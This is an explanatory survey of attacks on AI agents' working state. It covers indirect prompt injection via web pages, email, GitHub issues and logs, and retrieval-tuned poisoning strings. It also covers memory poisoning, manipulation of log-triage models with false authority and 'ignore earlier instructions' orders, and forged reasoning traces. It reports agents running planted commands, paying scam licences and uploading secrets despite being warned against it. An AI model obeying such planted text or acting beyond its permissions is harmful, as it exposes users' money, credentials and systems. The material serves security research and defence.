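# Attacks that read or alter the working state of AI agents

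## What is an agent's intermediate state, and who can reach it?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, an inbox or a payment service. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Companies sell agents that write code, browse the web, answer email and handle accounts. Between the user's request and the final answer, an agent accumulates tool calls and their results, documents, notes, memories, reasoning and logs, which together make up its intermediate state. Security researchers study this state because people other than the user can often read or write parts of it, and because anything that enters it can change what the agent does next.

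A language model without tools or memory is much easier to guard than an agent. It takes one input and returns one output, so filters on the input and output cover it (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). An agent takes in text at many points, and some of that text may have no effect until weeks later, in a session about something else.

### The agent loop

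The model itself runs nothing. It only writes requests, and other software decides whether and how to act on them. The loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, has five steps:

1. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a description of each and the format for its inputs.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the inputs.
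3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call.

The model receives a tool's description and result but never its code, so if the tool also does something else, nothing in the loop reveals it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The loop may then repeat several times before the user's software gets a reply.

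An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and because of step 4, a result that arrives early is still in the model's input at every later decision. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so that each old prompt forms the exact beginning of the new one. Anyone who can read one late request can therefore read nearly the whole history. OpenAI's servers could keep the earlier responses instead, but Codex does not use that option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items (called compaction), and later steps use that list instead.

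A model's context is the text it reads at a given step. Instructions, documents and earlier output appear there in one sequence, and labels called roles mark whose text each passage is. Codex uses four roles, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. A role is a weak guide to where text came from. Anthropic's interface puts tool results in messages with the user role, and Codex also uses the user role for instructions that it gathers from several sources. Models are trained to give the roles different weight. But language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out in introducing what became a standard test of agent security.

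Greshake, Endres and colleagues described this problem early, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text where a model would later retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email, and so affect other people's systems without any access to them. They compared processing untrusted retrieved data to running arbitrary code, and named the attack indirect prompt injection.

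*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a call to the model as LLM(I, D), where I is the instructions and D is the data the agent has collected. It divides D into a trusted part, D_T, and an untrusted part, D_U. An email contains both. The mail service generates the sender's address and the message identifier (D_T), while the sender chooses the subject and body (D_U). An attacker can add text only to D_U. The attack works if the model treats that text as part of I, which is instruction injection, or as part of D_T, which is agent data injection.

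### The kinds of intermediate state

Tool calls and tool results make up most of the context in a long task. The context also includes tool descriptions, which, like tool results, can come from outside. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a server describes what it offers in ordinary language. The agent chooses tools based on those descriptions, so a malicious server can describe a harmless tool and implement a harmful one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Bolin adds that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Retrieved documents usually arrive as tool results as well, but the tool's provider did not write them, so even a trustworthy tool can return a malicious document.

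Working files are the files that an agent writes or rereads as it works. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes project instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections. Claude Code loads both at the start of each session, as context, not as enforced rules. Teams share the project instructions along with their code, so a colleague who can edit the project can change what everyone's agent reads. For this reason, Claude Code asks for approval before a project's instruction file can pull in files from outside the project. An agent hosted on someone's own machine may store more. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) sorts such stored state into instructions, memory and configuration, and the configuration includes a schedule of recurring actions.

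Persistent memory survives from one session to the next. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it is a directory of files. The model sends requests to read or change a file, and the application carries them out on storage that it controls. Anthropic's servers also add a standing instruction to look in the directory before doing anything else. Other designs keep a database and search it. *MemLineage* (2026) describes the store as a set M, from which a query q selects a limited subset R(q) ⊆ M. The software inserts this subset into the next prompt, while entries that no query matches stay in the store. Either the agent or the software around it may have written the entries.

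A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes for itself before it acts or answers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic return it in encrypted form, and the agent's software passes it back with the next request. Developers who use Claude models see at most a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. On several models from 2026, Anthropic's servers also check that nothing before the trace has changed. If something has, they return an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the trace dropped instead. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this check is meant to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models, so any protection against tampering is a side benefit. Encryption covers only genuine traces, not forged reasoning, which is text that an attacker writes to imitate a trace.

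When several agents work on a task together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists messages between agents, along with web pages and files, among the inputs an attacker can craft. Chu describes how a compromised agent can pass malicious goals to other agents that trust it.

Logs are the records left after an agent runs. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace with four entries for each step: the user's input, the agent's reply, the tool call with its inputs, and the tool's response. Real systems may keep more or less. An agent doesn't normally read logs as it works, but it will if it has to diagnose a fault.

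### Paying an invoice, step by step

A small firm's bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the correct invoice from a paper supplier. The inbox contains invoice 1179 and a corrected version, invoice 1182, and the agent has to work out which one is due.

The software places the request in the context, after a system prompt written by the agent's developer. Outsiders cannot write to either. The company that runs the model reads both, and so does any router, a service that passes messages between the agent and that company. Because the agent resends the history each time it calls the model, they also read nearly everything described below.

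The agent searches the inbox, and the tool result contains both invoices. Anyone who knows the firm's address can add text to this result by sending an email, but they control only the subject and body. The mail service reads the search and could alter the results.

Next the agent opens the firm's payment policy on a shared drive. The policy requires a second approver for payments above £5,000 and confirmation by phone when a supplier changes bank. Every employee can read this document, a few can edit it, and the company that runs the drive can do both.

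The agent then writes notes to a working file: invoice 1182 replaces 1179, the amount is £2,340, the account number ends in 4471. Any person or program with access to the file's folder can read the notes and, if the permissions allow it, change them before the agent reads them again.

The agent searches its persistent memory for the supplier's name and finds an entry it wrote in an earlier session, in March. The entry records that the supplier moved to the account ending in 4471 and that someone confirmed this by phone. Whoever administers the memory store can read and edit the entry. If several people share the agent and its memory, a colleague may be able to plant an entry by talking to the agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, a regular user who can only send queries and has no direct access to the memory.

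Between these steps, the model compares the two invoices in a written reasoning trace. The bookkeeper might see a summary of the trace, but the full text is readable only on the servers of the company that runs the model.

The agent calls the payment tool with a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. The payment provider reads those four fields and writes the confirmation that the tool returns. A router could read or change the call on its way from the model to the agent's software. Someone watching the firm's network can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets that leave it, but not their text.

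Last, the software writes the calls and results to a log. The firm's IT staff can read it, and perhaps an outside monitoring company too. Nobody should be able to change it except by adding lines. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes a test of whether an attacker can alter or delete existing lines, since intruders often try to hide their traces.

By the end, the account number is in six places, and it can leak from any of them: the email, the notes, the memory entry, the reasoning trace, the tool call and the log. A false number in the email, the notes or the memory could mislead the agent before it pays. A change to the tool call could redirect the money even if the agent had checked the number carefully. A false number in the log would not redirect the payment, but it could hide where the money went.

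### Who can reach what

The table sets out six positions that an attacker might hold, with the usual limits of each.

| Adversary | Can read | Can write | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | Nothing directly, only what the agent sends out or does in public | The text of their own emails, web pages, comments or documents | The system prompt, the user's request, the sender's address and other fields that a service fills in |
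| Provider of a tool | The inputs of each call to that tool | The tool's description and its results | The rest of the context, except what the model copies into a call |
| Someone able to write to memory or disk | Whatever files and entries their access covers | Notes, project instructions, memory entries, sometimes configuration | Encrypted reasoning, and messages in transit |
| Operator of a router | Whole requests and responses, including tool calls | The same, in both directions | The text of encrypted reasoning, and files or memories that never enter the context |
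| Reader of stored logs | Whatever the software recorded | Nothing, if the log only accepts additions | The task while it runs, and the text of encrypted reasoning |
| Observer of network traffic | The size, timing and destination of encrypted packets | Nothing, if they only watch | The text itself |

One party can occupy several of these positions. The firm's mail service is a tool provider, and it also stores content that outsiders wrote. Positions can also change during an attack. If an email's author gets the agent to save a false entry, they have in effect gained write access to its memory. The effect may outlast the task, so Chu's survey separates attacks that last for one call to the model, for one session, or across sessions.

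The second row assumes that the tool doesn't run on the user's machine. A tool that does may have much wider access, and *AgentKernel* considers one that passes inspection and then opens files outside its declared scope. Codex confines its own command-line tool, but according to Bolin this does not cover tools from Model Context Protocol servers, which must provide their own safeguards.

Published studies tend to cover only part of the table. The attacker in *SafeClawBench* (2026) can influence the user's message, outside documents, tool results and proposed memory entries, but not the system prompt. Wang and colleagues exclude attackers who have taken over the operating system, and *AgentKernel* excludes attacks that rely on timing or power use. A defence that does well under such assumptions has not been tested against a router or a network observer.

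### What counts as a successful attack

Security researchers describe the harm in terms of two properties. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to read a piece of state can read it, so it fails if a monitoring company's employee copies the supplier's bank details out of the log. Integrity means that only the people and programs entitled to change the state can change it, and it fails if someone edits the account number in the notes. A failure of integrity often leads to a failure of confidentiality, because an agent that acts on planted text may send private data to the attacker, which is called exfiltration.

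Most studies report two measures, the attack success rate and utility. Debenedetti and colleagues define them through pairs of tasks. Each pair joins something the user wants, such as paying a bill from a file, with something the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. *AgentDojo* has four settings, with 40, 21, 20 and 16 user tasks, and 6, 5, 7 and 9 attacker's goals to go with them. All the combinations within each setting come to 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 test cases. Three figures follow:

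- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

The last two percentages need not add up to 100. An agent that reads a planted email, stops and pays nobody fails the user but does not help the attacker. If the agent pays both the supplier and the attacker, the case counts as a successful attack and a failure of utility. Code scores each case by checking the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts and inboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

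Other studies use the same name for different measures. Wang and colleagues average over a set of attack tasks and use a broader definition of success than achieving one specified goal. They count a task as a success if private data leaks, if the agent makes a forbidden tool call, or if harm occurs after the attacker has stopped sending anything. The number of attempts also makes a large difference. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports both the ordinary rate and the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so an attacker who can keep sending emails can have a good chance of success even when the rate per attempt is low.

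## How do documents and logs carry an attacker's instructions into an agent?

Instruction injection through a document takes four steps. An attacker plants text where an agent may look, the agent's search retrieves it, the model reads it together with the user's request, and the agent acts on it. The attack fails if any step fails. Many laboratory tests begin at the third step, with researchers placing the text in the model's context and counting how often the agent obeys. The resulting rate applies only to text the agent has already retrieved. Suppose an agent obeys 60% of the malicious emails it reads, but its search retrieves only one in a hundred of them. An attacker who sends one email then succeeds about 0.6% of the time (0.01 × 0.6).

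### Getting into the search results

An agent with a large inbox or document store reads only what its search returns. Many systems search by meaning. An embedding model, separate from the model that runs the agent, converts each document D and the query q into lists of numbers, E(D) and E(q). The software compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖)

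The retrieval system then passes the K highest-scoring documents to the model. A planted document reaches the model if fewer than K genuine documents score higher. An email made up of orders to an agent has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it tends to score badly.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often malicious documents reached the top search results. They used 11 standard collections for testing search engines, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it ranked in the top five. Plain malicious text never did. Copying the expected query into the document helped, but on one collection of debating arguments it worked only about 20% of the time. When the document began with a short string of words that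 a program had tuned against the embedding model, it reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the harder ones.

Success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the query, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In a collection where the tuned text always succeeded, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.64. In another, where some attempts failed, that similarity was as high as 0.82 for the failed attempts. An agent is therefore easiest to attack this way when its user asks about something the stored documents barely cover.

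The attacker has to guess the user's question and, to a large extent, the embedding model. Tuning a string for one question cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model. Strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked on other models 74% of the time on average, but strings tuned on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on OpenAI's only 10% of the time. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered retrieval by less than 10% on most collections, and tuning against several wordings at once recovered the loss. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine search by meaning with keyword search, or that re-sort the results with a second model. They acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

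They also tested whether the text changed the agent's actions, using real emails from the energy company Enron. An agent answered ten common questions about the emails, and the attacker had sent one malicious message for each question. The agent often reworded the question before searching, but the tuned message still reached the top five search results at least 98% of the time. In the most effective version of the attack, a single agent running on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but it ran a script to steal the user's login keys in only 2%. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the script ran in 80% of runs.

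Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusted a script from a teammate because it never saw the email or the user's question. This is plausible, but they also rewrote the malicious instructions for the multi-agent system, so the increase from 2% to 80% has two possible causes. The figures come from ten questions with five repetitions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### Planted instructions in the wild

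Public websites already contain instructions aimed at AI systems, though few are attempts at theft. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written about 81% of them. Many wanted to keep automated scrapers away from their content, expose bots that fill in forms, or make a scraper produce rubbish. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. About two thirds of the pages for which they found an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

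Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same public archive, Common Crawl, and published its findings in April 2026. It first matched known phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, notes on how to summarise a page, businesses promoting themselves, and attempts to keep agents away. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but the people who wrote them mostly seemed to be experimenting, and had not used the stronger techniques that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of pages, so the base may be very small. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email.

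By July 2026 there were clearer signs of criminal use. The security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In one, scammers built a documentation site for a fake programming library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches and agents looking for help with the library would find it on their own. In parts of the page that a human visitor would not see, they told AI agents that the only way to fix an error was to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. Four paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

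Scammers in the second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid instructions for models to treat the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they had the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web sources without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page.

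Neither campaign has a confirmed victim among AI agents. The cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for. Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

Attackers have an easier route on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Many projects now use agents to sort every new bug report or review every proposed change, so whatever a stranger posts reaches the agent without the agent having to search for it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined about 143 million reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. They first searched for phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, often from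 people discussing prompt injection. So they looked instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to software.

Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden passages written for AI systems. About two thirds came from projects leaving notes for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items searched. These attacks were more targeted than most on the web. More than half were aimed at the project's own agents, and one in five named the tools or output fields the agent actually used, so the attacker must have studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment instructing the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy a secret access token to a place from which it could leak. Because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, they would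 have missed attacks written in plain view.

Models seldom follow these real-world injections even when they read them. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models. Only one, a small and fast model, carried out any of them (19%), and it carried out none once the hidden comments were stripped. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages with injections, each in four formats, for 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials (1.6%).

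Models obeyed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received its full code. Most of the injections sit in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The code shows this, but in plain text the injection looks like the rest of the page. Part of the gap arose because the full code was often too long for the model to process, and about a fifth of the full-code trials ended in an error. Small models obeyed most often, at 8% on plain text.

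These low rates apply to crude text written for no particular agent, and summarising a page gives a model little opportunity to do harm. Chang and colleagues wrote text for one agent with known tools and got much higher rates. The 43 attacks on GitHub fall between the two.

### Why outsiders can write to logs

A log is a record that software keeps of what happens to it, including what strangers send. A web server records each address a visitor requests and the text the visitor's browser sends to identify itself. A login service may record the username from a failed attempt. When an application crashes on unexpected input, it often copies that input into the error message. In all these cases, the sender chooses the text and can get it into the log without an account, a stolen password or access to the log itself.

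An attacker can also get an agent to read planted text more easily through a log, because an agent that investigates a fault will look at recent errors, and the attacker can cause one. Error reports often end with a suggested repair, so an instruction to change a server's permissions looks less odd in a log than on a web page.

In December 2024 the security company Tenable told Google about this weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to Google's cloud customers. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider could place instructions in the part of a web request that identifies the browser. When the customer later asked about their logs, the assistant processed the instructions and could present a phishing link in its answer. The customer would see the planted text only by opening an extra panel of details.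 Google confirmed the problem and by March 2025 had stopped making links in log summaries clickable, but the assistant still read text that outsiders had written.

OpenClaw, an agent that people host on their own machines, had a similar flaw. It reads its own logs when it helps with troubleshooting, and it stored parts of incoming connection requests in them without cleaning or shortening them. Kerkhofs (2026) found in *Log poisoning in AI agents* that a stranger could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text this way if the agent was reachable from the internet. In the test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and did not act on it, so the attack failed at the last of its four steps. The maintainers fixed the flaw in February 2026.

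### Agents that repair what they read about

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that can act on what they read in logs. Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in Amazon's cloud as application logs, error reports, output from automated software builds, records of account activity and logs from small cloud functions. Ten are harmless controls with realistic errors. The other 32 each contain a planted command, such as one to give an account more permissions, copy data out or change a setting. Six of these would run any code the attacker chose. Some of the planted texts are openly worded as system overrides, while others are written to look like repair steps from a company's procedure manual.

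The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so the agent could issue them but none ran. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models five times on each text, or 160 trials per model on the 32 planted texts. Shah repeated all the trials under three sets of instructions. The first described the agent as a debugging assistant that can investigate and fix problems. The second added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The third told it to execute any fix directly.

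Shah separated two outcomes that other studies often combine. An agent obeys if its first dangerous command is the planted one, word for word. It is at least influenced if it issues any dangerous command. The table gives both outcomes and the results on the harmless logs. The column for agents told not to run fixes uses the second set of instructions, and the other columns use the first.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Same, when told not to run fixes | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one on harmless logs | Flagged the planted text |
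|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

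Disguised texts accounted for much of the attacks' success. GPT-4o refused one of the blunt texts in all five trials, but issued the planted command in all five when the text cited an invented procedure number. When Devstral issued one such command, its stated reason was that the log documented the solution. Given the six texts whose commands would run an attacker's code, six of the eight models issued the command at least once, while the two Claude models never did under any of the instructions tested.

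Telling the agent not to run fixes was the most effective measure in the study, and it is easy to add. With this instruction, every model except Llama obeyed the attacker in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still did so in 30%. The instruction also eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless logs. But the agent no longer repairs anything, which may have been the reason for installing it, and the Llama results show that a model may not follow the instruction. Shah recommends withholding the tools for making changes, or having a person approve each change, since neither depends on the model's judgement.

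Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, with no attacker involved, so some of its 99.4% in the fourth column reflects a general tendency to run whatever it reads. Planted text did not raise Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate of dangerous commands (15.6%, against 18% on harmless logs), but more than half of that 15.6% were the attacker's own commands.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show why obeying planted text and being influenced by it should be counted separately. Sonnet never issued the planted command, so a study that measured only obedience would have given it a perfect score. Yet it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials (19.4%), and in none of the 50 trials on harmless logs. Something in the planted texts evidently prompted those commands, which Shah describes as investigation and repair steps that the model came up with itself. It's unclear how harmful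 they were, because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, such as any change to permissions, without checking how accurate the patterns were, and a sensible repair could match too. The software also stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, so Sonnet might otherwise have gone on to issue the planted one.

Shah also argues that a model can recognise an attack and still do something dangerous. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a text suspicious and removed the web address that would have received the stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. Khodayari and colleagues found six trials in which a model identified the injection in a web page and followed it anyway. These cases are better evidence than the totals for the Claude models, which do not prove the point. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials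 and issued dangerous commands in 31, so the two groups may not overlap.

Shah ran four detectors that scan text for prompt injection on the agent's inputs. Microsoft's caught only the bluntest of the 32 planted texts, and Google's caught none. ProtectAI's open-source detector caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's did not examine tool results. According to Shah, all four caught the same text when it arrived without the log formatting around it. Shah thinks this is because the makers trained the detectors on blunt phrases, while timestamps, service names and error codes make a passage look like routine operations. The planted words were not encoded or hidden, so a detector that does well on isolated examples may offer little protection for an agent that reads logs. Checking the commands the agent issued worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have recognisable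 forms.

Shah wrote all the texts by hand and tested no commercial debugging agent. The test agent's tools accepted any command, whereas a real agent's tools may be more restricted. Several of the models were already old in April 2026, so their ranking matters less than how widely they differed. Under identical conditions, one model obeyed in most trials and another in none.

### Models that read logs for a security team

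Security teams use language models to read alerts and logs and report what they mean. Even if such a model has no tools, an attacker can gain from misleading it, because an intrusion it labels harmless may never reach a human analyst. The same web request can carry both the intrusion and text meant to make the model label it harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They generated log entries for attacks such as password guessing and attempts to run commands through a web form, and added planted text to a field that the attacker would control. They used four kinds of text:

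- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a security administrator
- an imitation of the log's own structure, so that the entry seems to end with an official verdict
- an order that looks like encoded data

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Combining four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each including 120 malicious entries.

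A direct order, the best-known form of prompt injection, never got the model to label a malicious entry benign. A false claim of authority did so 68% of the time when there was no defence. Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. Imitating the log's structure worked on 17% of labels but 96% of summaries. In one case, the model summarised an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", while a summary also counted if it left out the attack or played it down. None of those summaries would have counted if the scoring had required an explicit verdict of benign. But the broader standard is reasonable for summaries, since one that omits the attack misleads an analyst just as badly as an explicit verdict of benign would. A monitoring tool that looks for explicit verdicts would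 miss nearly all of these cases.

Pandey and Bhujang compared an undefended prompt with three simple defences. The first put each log field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second also deleted suspicious keywords. The third kept the tags but limited the model's output to fixed labels or sentences. The table gives the success rates of the strongest attack on labels and the strongest attack on summaries, and the average success rate over all tasks and kinds of text.

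| Defence | False authority, labels | Imitated structure, summaries | Average of all 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Tags and deleted keywords | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed outputs | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages fall steadily, but they include many attacks that never worked, and they obscure an increase for false authority. Adding fixed outputs to the tags raised that attack's success on labels from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model had already taken in the false claim, and that restricting its answers then led it to choose "benign" more often. The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be chance, but the rise to 33% probably isn't.

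They also built a simulated analyst, a program that imitates a model's answers using success rates from earlier research, so that others could repeat the experiment without paying for a model. The program was a poor substitute for a real model. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time with no defence, but the real figure for labels was 0%. Across all the label conditions, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real results and were off by an average of 30 percentage points. The simulation was based on older research, which described models that still obeyed direct orders. The real results also call for caution because they come from one old model and artificial logs.

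*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems and had Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 decide which security alerts to close. Planted orders almost never worked, making flash-lite close one case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker, which wrote text for the fields it controlled, saw only whether the alert was closed, and tried again. It succeeded with cover stories, such as a justification that cited a ticket number or a claim that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair. Flash-lite closed 22% of the targeted cases after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four.

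These figures exclude cases the models closed wrongly without any attacker's text, 19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4. For flash-lite, ordinary misjudgement was as serious a problem as manipulation. A cover story is hard to filter out because it contains no instructions. A model can follow its instruction to treat every field as data and still believe false claims in those fields.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. Under these limits, the adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict, but hid none. Gemini 4 closed two of the alerts, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. Without an adaptive attacker, the model hid none of 25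 attacks in the first three simulations but hid four in the next three.

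## Why do models trust reasoning they did not write?

A reasoning trace is useful only if the model acts on it. An agent that has compared two invoices and concluded that the later one is due goes on to pay it without repeating the comparison. A model can therefore trust a claim more when it appears to be the model's own reasoning than when it appears in an email or a log. An attacker might end an email with forged reasoning, a few lines that read like an agent's private notes and conclude that someone has already confirmed the new bank details. The agent receives these lines inside a tool result, labeled as such, so in principle they deserve no more trust than the rest of the email.

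Models often trust reasoning they did not write. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this happens because models judge whose text they are reading largely by how it sounds, and only weakly by its label. They call this role confusion and think it underlies other kinds of prompt injection too. On their account, a command planted in a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write.

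A model could resist a planted command in two ways. It could identify that the text came from a tool and ignore any command in it, however it is worded. Or it could have learned in training that a request to upload a file of passwords is usually an attack. A model that relies on the second method may resist almost all known attacks and still fail against a new one. Ye and colleagues designed their forged reasoning as a new attack. A model that identified the true source of the text would resist it.

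### Forged reasoning in a web page

Ye and colleagues tested an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of secrets. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page and warned it not to carry out malicious commands in the page. The researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version hid an ordinary injection, which was a command to upload the secrets, written as if it came from a user. The other hid the same kind of command, followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it.

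On the OpenAI models tested, all from 2025, the ordinary injection succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With forged reasoning, the rate was 56–70% on every model. These figures count any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed. In one transcript, the agent noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then followed the forged reasoning and did so anyway.

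This comparison does not show whether the forgery worked because of its argument for uploading the file, which the ordinary injection lacked. Ye and colleagues investigated this in ordinary chats, without tools, using 313 harmful requests. Forged reasoning got six models to comply about 60% of the time on average, against 0–4% for the bare requests and standard jailbreaks. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

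The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model rewrote each one in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the mannerisms of the target's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. In a finer test on gpt-oss-20b, turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard prose alone lowered the rate to 26%, while changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. Ye and colleagues did not repeat the rewriting test on agents, so it is an inference that style also explains the 56–70%.

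### Measuring whose text a model takes it to be

A change in behaviour doesn't show whether the model mistook the source of the text or recognised the source and obeyed anyway. To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate a passage's role from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each token (a word or part of one). They built a probe as follows:

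1. They took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text, with no conversations among them.
2. They put each passage inside each of five role labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
3. They ran every version through the model and recorded its activations.
4. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each role, to predict which label a token had been inside.

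In normal conversations, label and style always go together, so a classifier trained on those conversations could learn to recognise either. Here the words are identical under all five labels, so the classifier can learn only the effect of the label. For a token t with activations h_t, it gives a reasoning score, P(reasoning | h_t), and a corresponding score for each of the other roles.

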